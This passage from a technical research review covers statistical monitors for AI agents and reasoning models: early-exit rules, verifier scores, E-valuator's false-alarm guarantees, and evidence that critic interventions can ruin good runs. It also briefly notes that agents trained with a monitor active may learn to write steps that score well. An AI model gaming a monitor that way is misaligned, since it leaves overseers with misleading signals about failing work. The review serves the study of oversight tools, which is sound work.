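They also had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rate, from 10 to 100, how well the retained reasoning supported the final answer. Among correct answers, those given after early exit scored lower than those given after full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons, which covered four rules, four models and four benchmarks. This was expected, because a prefix usually contains less of the derivation than a full trace, but the size of the loss varied widely. For DEER, it was 3.6 points with Qwen3.5-4B on GPQA Diamond and 27.0 with Qwen3.5-9B on TruthfulQA. For TERMINATOR, it reached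 73.0.

These ratings come from a single automated judge, and a different judge might give different scores. Early exit isn't the only cause of poorly supported answers, since full reasoning also produced some. Still, a correct answer is harder for a person to check when half its derivation is missing.

### Settings, model size and caching

Nguyen and colleagues ran each rule with only one setting per type of task. With its threshold at 0.95, DEER lost 5.1 points on mathematics and science with gpt-oss-20b. Mo and colleagues got a similar loss at the same threshold, but almost none at 0.995. DEER might therefore have done much better in the audit with a stricter threshold. Comparing rules at equal savings avoids this problem. When Mo and colleagues compared them at a saving of 28%, DEER lost 0.5 points and the best agreement rule lost 6.0.

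The audit also changed PUMA's settings, requiring a confidence of 0.90 instead of 0.98 and dividing traces into steps of 200 characters. With these settings, PUMA lost 2.5 points with gpt-oss-20b and 15.1 with Qwen3.5-4B, whereas Min and colleagues found no average loss with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The results for the two hidden-state rules are the least certain. Nguyen and colleagues retrained both on competition mathematics, so the coding and factuality tests were unfamiliar material. But TERMINATOR also failed on mathematics and science. With R1-Qwen3-8B it scored 0.286, compared with 0.269 for no reasoning and 0.766 for full reasoning. A score this low may reflect a problem with the retraining or the threshold.

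*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tests a hidden-state probe trained on MATH-500. On new benchmarks, the probe did better than cutting every trace at a fixed percentage of its length. It saved 35% of the reasoning tokens on GPQA Diamond and 25% on AIME 2025. On a set of logic puzzles, though, it saved only 6% and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

All the models in the audit are small by the standards of late 2026, but there is some evidence from larger ones. DEER also passed Mo and colleagues' tests with a 32-billion-parameter model, and Ballon and colleagues included a 120-billion-parameter model in their study of right answers turning wrong. None of these studies tested a leading commercial model.

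Nguyen and colleagues also assume ideal caching, so that a check never requires the model to reprocess the earlier reasoning. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) gives an example in which the saving depends on this assumption. Qwen3-32B solves a problem about two people's ages in 1,065 tokens, including the answer. A monitor that checks at 0, 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 tokens and then stops uses 796 tokens, a saving of 25%. Without caching, the customer has to resend the earlier reasoning for each check and each time the model resumes, which adds 3,328 input tokens, not counting the question. If an input token costs a quarter as much as an output token, the total is equivalent to 1,628 output tokens, or 53% more than letting the model finish.

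An operator who runs the model can avoid most of this cost. When Dong and colleagues served Qwen3-8B with software that reused the cached reasoning, average response time fell in proportion to the drop in tokens generated. So the audit's token counts are a reasonable guide for such an operator, but not for a customer who pays for every input token.

The audit's main results also lack a comparison with a plain token limit. Dong and colleagues made that comparison for 15 combinations of model and benchmark, tuning each rule so that it should lose at most 5% of all questions through early stopping. A fixed limit saved 20.5% of the tokens on average, and a trained rule that combined eight signals saved 22.7%. A rule based only on agreement saved less than the fixed limit in 14 of the 15 cases. The trained rule was clearly better on mathematics with the Qwen3 models, where it saved 10 to 17 percentage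 points more than the limit, but on MMLU-Pro it saved less than the limit with all four models. A rule tuned on one benchmark and used on another lost more than the permitted 5% in 18 of 44 pairs. Retuning it on the new benchmark brought the loss below 5% every time.

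## Verifier scores with a set limit on false alarms

Dong and colleagues set a limit on lost questions, but it often failed on a new benchmark. A monitor that aborts runs needs a more reliable limit, and statistical methods can provide one for any monitor that scores a run after each step. The scores usually come from a *verifier*, a separate model that reads the prefix and rates it. Some verifiers are *process reward models*, trained to score single steps. Others are *judge models*, ordinary language models prompted to rate the prefix.

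### Where verifier scores come from

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a process reward model on 800,000 human labels. People labelled each step in 75,000 solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The model learned to predict the label at the end of each step. It scores a whole solution by multiplying the step probabilities, so steps at 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.53. Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among finished solutions, not to stop unfinished ones.

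*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the human labels with sampling. A model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step's label depends on whether the continuations reach the known answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with human labels and labels from a judge model, testing how well the resulting verifiers found the first wrong step. The verifier trained on human labels did best, with an average score of 56.5 out of 100, compared with 46.5 for the judge model's labels and 40.1 for sampling, though the human-labelled set was less than a third the size of the others.

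They explain that a model can reach the right answer from a wrong step, so continuations measure the chance of eventual success rather than the correctness of the step. That is a defect in a verifier meant to find errors, but an abort monitor needs an estimate of this chance because it should not stop a run over a mistake that the agent will probably correct.

Sampled labels are noisy, however. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) notes that the share of successful continuations is only an estimate. If the true chance of success is 10%, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time, and the estimate will be zero. Sampling also takes a lot of computation for agents. Eight continuations from each of 50 steps would use about as much as 200 full runs, and *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) calls the method infeasible for long, complex tasks. For mathematical proofs,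 *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from the proof checker Lean instead.

A judge model needs no step labels. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a problem and the agent's tool calls so far, and asked for a probability of success. They added the threat "or else I will switch to OpenAI" to the instruction to return only the number.

A judge can appear to detect faults that its input doesn't show. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the original, correct runs just as often because its input was identical. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught every fault of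 these types and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

### Why a low score is not enough

A monitor can abort a run when its score falls below a threshold. The score estimates how likely the run is to succeed, whereas the false-positive rate is the share of successful runs that the monitor stops. Setting the threshold to 0.01 therefore does not guarantee that the monitor will stop at most 1% of good runs.

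Sadhuka and colleagues give an example in which the score is perfectly calibrated but the rule still fails. In 100,000 runs, the verifier gives 99,000 a score of 0.005 and the other 1,000 a score of 0.5. If no run is aborted, 495 of the low-scoring runs and 500 of the high-scoring runs succeed. Aborting every run that scores below 0.01 therefore stops 495 of the 995 runs that would have succeeded, a false-positive rate of about 50%.

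For a single check with a calibrated score, the relation is

φ = (average score of the stopped runs) × (share of runs stopped) / (share of runs that would succeed).

The same threshold can therefore be safe for an agent that usually succeeds and disastrous for one that usually fails.

Repeated checks increase the chance of stopping a good run. Suppose each check wrongly stops 2% of the good runs that reach it, independently of earlier checks. A good run passes 50 checks with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the monitor stops about 64% of good runs within 50 checks and 87% within 100.

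Real errors are rarely independent, since a run that looks bad at one step tends to look bad at the next. The error rate of a single check is therefore a poor guide to the total. With 50 checks that each wrongly stop 2% of good runs, the total could be anywhere from 2%, if they all stop the same runs, to 100%, if they each stop different ones. To guarantee a total of at most 5% however the errors overlap, an operator could allow each check an error rate of 0.1%, but such strict checks would miss many failures.

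Statisticians know this problem from experiments in which someone repeatedly checks the results and stops when they seem significant. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) warns that in tests of website designs, this can push false positives well above the stated level. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and tested the data 241 times, once after every ten respondents. The conventional test produced far too many false positives, while a test designed for repeated looks stayed below its 5% limit.

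Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, show that a monitor's savings depend heavily on how it divides the error allowance. Their monitor reads an agent's hidden states after each of the first six rounds and can abort the run each time. It searches 46,656 ways of dividing the allowance among the rounds and keeps the one that saves the most computation while letting enough good runs pass all six checks. With a target of losing at most 10% of good runs, this saved 24.7% to 60.2% of the tokens across three small models and two simulated environments, while giving every round the same allowance saved at most 8.3%.

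### Testing for failure after every step

E-valuator turns any verifier's scores into a test that remains valid however often the monitor checks. In statistics, a false alarm means rejecting a true *null hypothesis*. Sadhuka and colleagues want to limit the number of successful runs that the monitor stops, so their null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, and the alternative is that it will fail.

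Let *S*₁, …, *S*ₜ be the scores so far. Let *p*₁ be the probability density of such a sequence among successful runs, and *p*₀ its density among failing runs. The monitor computes the ratio

*M*ₜ = *p*₀(*S*₁, …, *S*ₜ) / *p*₁(*S*₁, …, *S*ₜ),

which starts at 1 and rises when the scores look more like those of a failing run.

Suppose a verifier gives only two scores, "low" and "high", and each step's score is independent of the others. It scores 20% of the steps "low" in successful runs and 60% in failing ones. Each low score multiplies *M* by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. After the scores low, low, high, low, *M* is 13.5. One more low score raises it to 40.5.

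In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a fair game. It can rise for a while, but its average over all successful runs stays at 1. Such a process is called a *martingale*.

By *Ville's inequality*, a monitor that stops a run as soon as *M* reaches 1/α will stop at most a share α of successful runs. Let φ be the share of successful runs it stops. Stopping at that point cannot raise the average of *M* over successful runs above 1. The stopped runs contribute at least φ × 1/α to that average, and the other runs' contribution is not negative because *M* is never negative. So φ/α ≤ 1, which means φ ≤ α.

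With α at 5%, the threshold is 20, and at most 5% of successful runs will ever reach it, however many steps the agent takes. In the example, the ratio in a failing run grows by a factor of nearly 1.5 per step on average and reaches 20 after roughly eight steps. On failing runs, the expected logarithm of the ratio grows at least as fast as that of any other process for which Ville's inequality gives the same limit on false alarms.

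In practice, nobody knows the two densities. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio with classifiers trained on finished runs. If *g*ₜ is the estimated probability of success given the scores so far, and π is the agent's overall success rate, Bayes' rule gives

*M*ₜ = ((1 − *g*ₜ) / *g*ₜ) × (π / (1 − π)).

They fit a separate logistic regression for each step, using only the runs that reached that step. If failing runs tend to be longer, the fact that a run is still going is evidence that it will fail.

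The second factor corrects for the agent's success rate, which a fixed score threshold does not account for. *M* reaches 20 when the estimated chance of success drops to 2% for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, but at 31% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm limit may therefore stop a strong agent's run when it still has almost a one-in-three chance of success. Whether stopping it is worthwhile depends on what the operator does next.

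### A threshold from successful runs

An estimated ratio is not an exact martingale, so the threshold 1/α no longer guarantees the limit on false alarms. E-valuator therefore sets its threshold using data.

1. Set aside finished runs that played no part in training the classifiers, and keep the *n* successful ones.
2. Compute *M* after every step of each run, and record the run's highest value.
3. Sort these *n* maxima from lowest to highest.
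4. Use the *k*-th as the threshold, where *k* is the smallest number for which Pr[Binomial(*n*, 1 − α) ≥ *k*] ≤ δ.

A run triggers an alarm only if its highest *M* exceeds the threshold. Comparing maxima therefore accounts for the false alarms that could accumulate over repeated checks. The monitor's true false-positive rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted chance that the calibration runs were misleading. With 100 successful calibration runs and α and δ both set to 5%, *k* is 99, so only one run's maximum lies above the threshold.

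With too few runs, no threshold qualifies. The most cautious choice is the highest of the *n* maxima. This fails if more than a share α of all successful runs would exceed it, and the chance of drawing *n* runs that all miss this share is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. The guarantee therefore requires

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or *n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

With both numbers at 5%, 58 runs give 0.051 and 59 give 0.0485, so the minimum is 59.

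| Limit on false positives (α) | Chance of a misleading sample (δ) | Successful runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 29 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 5% | 149 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 4.5% | 0.5% | 116 |
| 0.9% | 0.1% | 765 |

The last two rows split an overall limit between α and δ, as Sadhuka and colleagues do. Averaged over all possible calibration samples, the false-positive rate can be as high as α + δ, so setting both to 5% guarantees only that the average is at most 10%. For an overall limit of 5%, they set α to 4.5% and δ to 0.5%.

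These counts include only successful runs, since failed runs do not help set the threshold. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time needs about 200 runs to produce 59 successes, and the classifiers need additional, separate runs. If the sample is too small, E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never stops a run. At the minimum sample size, it may catch few failures, because one unusual success can greatly raise the highest maximum.

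Ruan and colleagues reach the same minimums of 149 and 299 for their hidden-state monitor, so the requirement is not specific to E-valuator's design, and a better probe would not lower it. An operator can use less data only by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that limits the false-positive rate on average over calibration samples. It needs 19 successful runs for a 5% limit and 99 for 1%, but an operator with an unlucky sample may exceed the limit without knowing it.

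### Results with three agents

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets with three agents. Two of them, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 judged them. The third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step, with the Math-Shepherd process reward model as its verifier.

| Dataset | Agent | Verifier's ROC-AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical questions) | OctoTools | 0.70 | 0.02 |
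| MATH | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| HotpotQA (general questions) | Aviary | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| AIME | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| GSM8K | Aviary | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| MMLU-Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The experiments used 20% of each dataset for calibration and the rest for testing, with 50 random splits. E-valuator's average false-positive rate stayed within the limit at every setting on all six datasets. The table below shows HotpotQA with the limit at 40%, which is far too lax for most uses but shows the differences clearly. Statisticians call recall *power*.

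| Method | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when the raw score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score with a threshold from calibration runs | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator had the highest recall of the methods that stayed within the false-alarm limit. But it also stopped 2.5 times as many good runs as the last method in the table, so part of its advantage comes from raising more of the false alarms the limit allows. The judge's scoring may cause this gap. If the judge tends to give round scores, many runs share the same lowest score, and no threshold can separate them.

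The savings were modest. On MATH, aborting the flagged runs cut token use to 84% of the original and accuracy from 57% to 49%, which is 86% of the original. Skipping a random 16% of the problems would have kept about 84% of both the tokens and the correct answers, so E-valuator was only slightly better than chance by this measure. The other methods did worse, using more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. E-valuator's best result was 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens, a more useful margin over chance.

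With verifiers this weak, no test could have done very well. On MATH, many of the alarms came after the agent's first step, when little could have gone wrong. The verifier may have been detecting hard problems rather than errors, as many of the hidden-state probes did.

Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the raw score. They used a newer process reward model and tested on MATH with Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The single threshold caught about as many failures as E-valuator and caught them earlier, typically about halfway through the solution. On Mistral, the version of E-valuator that uses Ville's threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit both when the limit was 5% and when it was 10%, while the version with a calibrated threshold stayed within it.

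This contradicts the large advantage that Sadhuka and colleagues found for the density ratio. The studies used different verifiers, which may explain the discrepancy, since earlier scores add little when the latest one already summarises the run well. The quality of the signal mattered more than the choice of test. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors using the process reward model caught more than 90% of Mistral's failures, while the same monitors using Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half.

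An operator who cares more about missed failures can limit those instead. Sadhuka and colleagues note that this only requires swapping the two hypotheses, and Schirmer and colleagues do it with a single threshold. The false-positive rate then depends on the verifier's quality, and it was higher for Claude than for Mistral.

### Counting words of uncertainty

The same statistics work without a verifier. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) count phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the reasoning to keep models from labouring over questions that lack the information needed to answer them. They treat a stop on any well-posed question as a false positive, even if the model would have answered it incorrectly.

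Their list has 102 phrases, and the monitor checks every 250 tokens. One of their two rules, Renewal, compares the count *N*ₜ after *t* tokens with the number expected from the model's reasoning on well-posed questions. If the gap between phrases averages μ tokens with standard deviation σ, the statistic is

*Z*ₜ = (*N*ₜ − *t*/μ) / √(*t*σ²/μ³).

Suppose μ and σ are both 200. After 2,000 tokens, the expected count is 10 and the denominator is about 3.2. A single test at the 5% level would stop the model at 16 phrases. To allow for 20 checks, the rule tests each at 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or 0.26%, which raises the threshold to 19 phrases. This correction assumes that the checks are independent, which they are not, and Xie and colleagues treat it as an approximation.

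Their other rule, Maxwise, avoids the assumption the same way E-valuator does. It records the highest density of these phrases in each calibration trace and sets its threshold from those maxima.

Xie and colleagues calibrated both rules on GSM8K and tested them with 12 models on four sets of mathematics questions. Only one of the four sets, GSM-MC, draws its well-posed questions from GSM8K. Each cell gives the false-positive rate, then the share of unanswerable questions on which the rule stopped.

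| Rule | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token limit | 4.5% / 32% | 0.6% / 9% | 20.7% / 62% | 12.9% / 40% |
| DEER's confidence score | 5.1% / 37% | 2.1% / 19% | 16.7% / 62% | 20.2% / 53% |
| Renewal | 3.8% / 70% | 2.9% / 47% | 1.1% / 71% | 0.8% / 66% |
| Maxwise | 5.4% / 71% | 5.5% / 49% | 3.2% / 73% | 2.6% / 75% |

All four rules behaved similarly on familiar well-posed questions, but the token limit and the confidence score failed on MiP and MMLU, where well-posed questions need longer reasoning. The phrases transferred much better, probably because a model that has all the information seldom writes that some is missing. For the same reason, a monitor that looks for these phrases should save little on ordinary benchmark questions, which have answers.

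### What the limit covers

The guarantee applies to future runs that resemble the calibration runs, with the same agent, verifier and mix of tasks. The limit holds on average over that mix, but may not hold for each kind of task. If 90 of every 100 successes come from easy tasks and 10 from hard ones, a 5% limit allows the monitor to stop half of the hard successes.

The mathematics also assumes that the calibration runs are independent. Ten attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail for the same reasons, so 59 successes on six problems are much weaker evidence than 59 successes on 59 problems.

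A new model version breaks the guarantee even if the tasks and the verifier stay the same. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) divides a verifier's error into two parts:

score − *q*(new) = (score − *q*(old)) + (*q*(old) − *q*(new)),

where *q* is the chance that the old or the new model succeeds from the current prefix. If the score is 0.60 and the chance rises from 0.55 to 0.80, an overestimate of 0.05 becomes an underestimate of 0.20. A better model will also solve some problems that the old one could not. If the verifier still gives low scores to work on those problems, the old threshold will stop many of the new successes.

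Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, found that process reward models often overestimate the chance of success, especially for weak models and for hard problems unlike their training data. A monitor using these scores would make the opposite error and let too many failing runs continue.

A threshold can fail on new tasks even when the scores still rank runs correctly. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a monitor applied unchanged to another project's agents had a ROC-AUC of 0.745, better than any verifier in the E-valuator tests. But with its false-alarm limit set at 5%, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, partly because 61% of the failing runs ended within three steps of going wrong. New tasks can also raise the false-alarm rate. A hidden-state probe that Xie and colleagues calibrated for Qwen3-14B on GSM8K wrongly stopped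 the model on 6% of the well-posed questions in GSM-MC, but on about 40% of those in MiP and in MMLU.

The monitor can change the runs it scores. If developers train an agent with the monitor switched on, the agent may learn to write steps that score well, and the densities estimated from earlier runs would then no longer apply. Restarts have a similar but milder effect. Only tasks where the first attempt raised an alarm get a second one, so second attempts involve a harder mix of tasks than the calibration runs did. To restore the guarantee after any such change, the operator has to let new runs finish without intervention until at least 59 have succeeded for the 5% limit, or 299 for the 1% limit.

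## An accurate failure predictor that made agents worse

A limit on false alarms caps how many good runs a monitor interrupts, but it doesn't control what happens to those runs afterwards. If the monitor aborts a good run, that run is lost. Many monitors instead flag a doubtful step and let the agent continue, so a false alarm does harm only if it causes the agent to fail. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found that this can happen often enough to cancel the benefit of all the correct alarms.

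Their monitor is a *critic*, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters that they trained to predict whether an agent's current action will lead to failure. On held-out examples it had a ROC-AUC of 0.936, far above any verifier in the E-valuator experiments. When the predicted probability of failure passed a threshold, normally 0.6, the system intervened in one of two ways. *Rollback* undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again. *Append* keeps the action and adds a message saying that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure" and asking the agent to reconsider. In both cases the agent keeps the rest of its history, so neither is a clean restart.

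### Recovery and disruption

Vasudev and colleagues compared outcomes on the same tasks with and without the monitor. The results here come from one run of Qwen-3-8B on 100 HotPotQA questions.

| | Succeeds with monitor | Fails with monitor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without monitor | 47 | 11 | 58 |
| Fails without monitor | 7 | 35 | 42 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The *recovery rate* (*r*) is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, here 7 of 42, or 17%. The *disruption rate* (*d*) is the share of succeeding runs that it ruins, here 11 of 58, or 19%. If *q* is the success rate without the monitor, then the success rate with it is *q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*r*, and

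change in success = (1 − *q*)*r* − *qd*.

This is positive when (1 − *q*)*r* > *qd*. Adding (1 − *q*)*d* to both sides gives (1 − *q*)(*r* + *d*) > *d*, so intervention helps only when

1 − *q* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

In the example, intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 53% of the time. It fails 42% of the time, so it answers four fewer questions correctly with the monitor. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) had used much the same calculation for models that revise their own answers, measuring how often a right answer stays right (1 − *d*) and how often a wrong one becomes right (*r*).

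The formula is true by arithmetic for any set of paired runs, so it always matches the results of the runs used to calculate *r* and *d*. It makes a prediction only when *r* and *d* come from other runs.

Both rates depend on the critic as well as the agent. Roughly, *r* is the critic's recall times the chance that a flagged failing run recovers, and *d* is its false-positive rate times the chance that a flagged good run goes wrong. A critic that never raised a false alarm would have a *d* near zero, so even a poorly designed intervention could do almost no damage.

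### Results on three benchmarks

HotPotQA contains general questions that may need several searches. GAIA contains tasks for a general assistant, such as using tools to find and combine information. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores in a simulated home by typing commands. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs, with the critic's scores left unadjusted.

| Benchmark | Agent | No monitor | Rollback | Append |
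|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | – |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 to 29 points on HotPotQA and about 34 on GAIA. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect changes of at least 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA (which had only 30 tasks), and 4 on ALFWorld. By that standard, the only other clear result is Qwen's loss with append on HotPotQA.

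The 2.8-point gain on ALFWorld amounts to about 17 more successes in 606 runs. Its p-value is 0.014, but the gain comes from the best of four variants. The p-values in the paper's tables are uncorrected, and if this one is too, correcting for the four variants raises it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as directional evidence.

Intervention can fail to help even when the failure rate is high. When Qwen wrote software patches in a single attempt, without tools or tests, it failed 90% of the time. Rollback lowered its success rate from 10.0% to 7.8%, and append left it unchanged. The alarm gave the model no new information to work with, so *r* was close to zero.

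The paper's success rates are a safer guide than its pooled recovery and disruption counts, which are inconsistent with them. The counts give MiniMax a disruption rate of 35% across HotPotQA and GAIA. But its success rate on HotPotQA fell from 64% to 38%, so rollback must have ruined at least 41% of the runs there that would have succeeded, even if it rescued none of the others. The minimum on GAIA is higher.

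### How a warning ruins a good run

Every disruption on HotPotQA occurred on a question that the agent would otherwise have answered correctly within its first two steps. When asked which *Roseanne* star appears in *Scream 2*, Qwen immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic flagged this, so the agent searched instead. The critic flagged the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without giving an answer. In another case, three alarms led the agent to abandon a correct date, 1974, and it ended with 2004. The interventions sometimes helped. Qwen first guessed that Nick Carter had released more solo albums than Brady Seals, but after three interventions it searched and corrected its answer.

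With MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs that ended without any answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Much of its collapse therefore came from the agent being kept from answering rather than being persuaded of wrong answers.

Early alarms can also be premature when the agent has made a real mistake. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents using websites and desktop programs corrected 725 of their 1,403 errors without help, often within a few steps.

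Vasudev and colleagues recommend forbidding interventions in the first two steps. They estimate that this recovers 2 to 3 points where agents usually succeed. On ALFWorld, though, allowing only late interventions removed the gain. Qwen's success rate was then 4.3% with rollback and 5.8% with append, no better than without a monitor.

### Was the critic accurate in use?

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction isn't enough to make intervention safe. Their data also support a simpler explanation, that the critic was much less accurate on live runs than on the held-out examples.

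In the run of 100 questions above, the system intervened three or more times on 78, but only 42 of the 100 would have failed without the monitor. The system therefore intervened three or more times on at least 36 of the 58 questions the agent would have got right. That is a false-positive rate of at least 62%, which is above any reasonable limit.

Random alarms did nearly as well as the critic's. With rollback on HotPotQA, Qwen scored 51.0% when the critic chose where to intervene and 49.0% when the system intervened equally often at random steps. Vasudev and colleagues take this as a sign that most of the harm comes from intervening at all, rather than from intervening at the wrong steps. But a critic that could tell good runs from bad ones should have left most of the good ones alone, which random alarms could not do.

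A high ROC-AUC is compatible with this, because it may mostly reflect how hard the tasks are, as it did for many of the hidden-state probes. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in agents. A score based only on how often each task fails reached a pooled ROC-AUC of up to 0.945, slightly above the critic's, while early monitors that read the run scored 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing runs of the same task. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) studied coding agents and found that the difficulty of the issue alone gave 0.92, while predictors that read the trajectory gave about 0.62. Neither result shows that this critic relied on difficulty, but its held-out score of 0.936 does not rule that out.

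### Larger critics, other thresholds and perfect prediction

Vasudev and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter critic in four configurations. The best had a ROC-AUC of 0.927, slightly below the small critic's. They suspect that the variety of the training data matters more than the critic's size. They used only the small critic for live interventions.

Changing the threshold didn't help either. With rollback on HotPotQA, Qwen scored between 43% and 54% at six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, compared with 57% without the monitor. The scores varied irregularly, falling from 51% at 0.4 to 43% at 0.5 and returning to 51% at 0.6, which suggests several percentage points of noise.

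*Temperature scaling* calibrates the critic's scores by dividing its log-odds by a number *T* fitted for each agent. For GLM, *T* was 8.81, so a raw score had to exceed about 97% to pass the threshold of 0.6. For MiniMax, *T* was 1.05, so the effective threshold hardly changed. Calibration therefore cut interventions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM, but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax, the agent that most needed fewer. With append, it raised GLM's success rate on GAIA from 23.3% to 31.1% and lowered Qwen's on ALFWorld from 8.6% to 7.8%. Both changes are within the noise, but this is what fewer interventions should do if they were harming GLM on GAIA and helping Qwen on ALFWorld.

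To see what a perfect predictor could achieve, Vasudev and colleagues counted only the interventions on runs that would have failed. With *d* at zero, the gain is (1 − *q*)*r*. On HotPotQA, this gain was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, but that requires a second full run and a judge that is never wrong. The perfect-predictor gains are upper limits for rollback as they built it, and an intervention that rescued twice as many failing runs would have twice the limit.

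### The 50-task pilot

Because *r* and *d* vary so much between agents, Vasudev and colleagues propose measuring them before deployment. The operator runs 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention, estimates *r*, *d* and the failure rate, and switches the monitor on only if the failure rate exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*) by a safety margin.

In the ALFWorld pilot, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%, so the threshold was 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, which favoured intervention. The expected change was 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of 4.5 points. Qwen also gained in the full test, but by less than expected, with 2.8 points for the best variant and 1.1 for calibrated rollback, the mechanism used in the pilots.

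The pilot could easily have got the direction of the effect wrong. In 50 tasks, those rates amount to about five recoveries and three disruptions. If the intervention had no net effect, each changed outcome would be equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption, and a split at least that uneven would occur 73% of the time. Running every task three times would give about 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions, but chance would still produce a split at least that uneven 23% of the time. If 17% of outcomes change, as in the pilot, an operator would need roughly 1,700 tasks to detect a gain of 2.8 points reliably.

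Some outcomes would change even without a monitor, because agents vary from run to run. On HotPotQA, runs with different seeds disagreed on 8 questions for Qwen and 11 for GLM, so some of the 18 changed outcomes in the first table were probably luck. If an intervention has no effect and a share *x* of all tasks flips in each direction by chance, then *r* is *x*/(1 − *q*), *d* is *x*/*q*, and the threshold equals the failure rate, 1 − *q*. So when the failure rate is only a few points above the threshold, the intervention may have no effect.

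A small pilot can still detect a large loss. A loss like MiniMax's on HotPotQA would mean at least 13 more disruptions than recoveries in 50 tasks, which is unlikely to be chance. Vasudev and colleagues see detecting such losses as the test's main use. They tested it only within one benchmark and doubt that rates measured on question answering would carry over to coding.

### How far the result reaches

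The interventions were deliberately weak, and an agent that receives the append message learns that something may be wrong, but not what. When the agent's own model wrote a more specific warning, Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57% without a monitor, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that richer feedback is as likely to disrupt an agent as to rescue it.

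The accuracy of feedback seems to matter more than the amount. *RIPPLE* (2026) stopped coding agents at the same point and varied only the critique they received. Compared with no critique, a specific and correct one raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points, while a generic one of the same length raised it by 2.2. A fluent but wrong critique lowered it by 14.2 points. Agents may not need a diagnosis to recover from tool failures. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) warned agents when a tool returned a suspicious result and listed alternative tools. In tests with planted faults, this raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. The warning had no measurable effect without the list.

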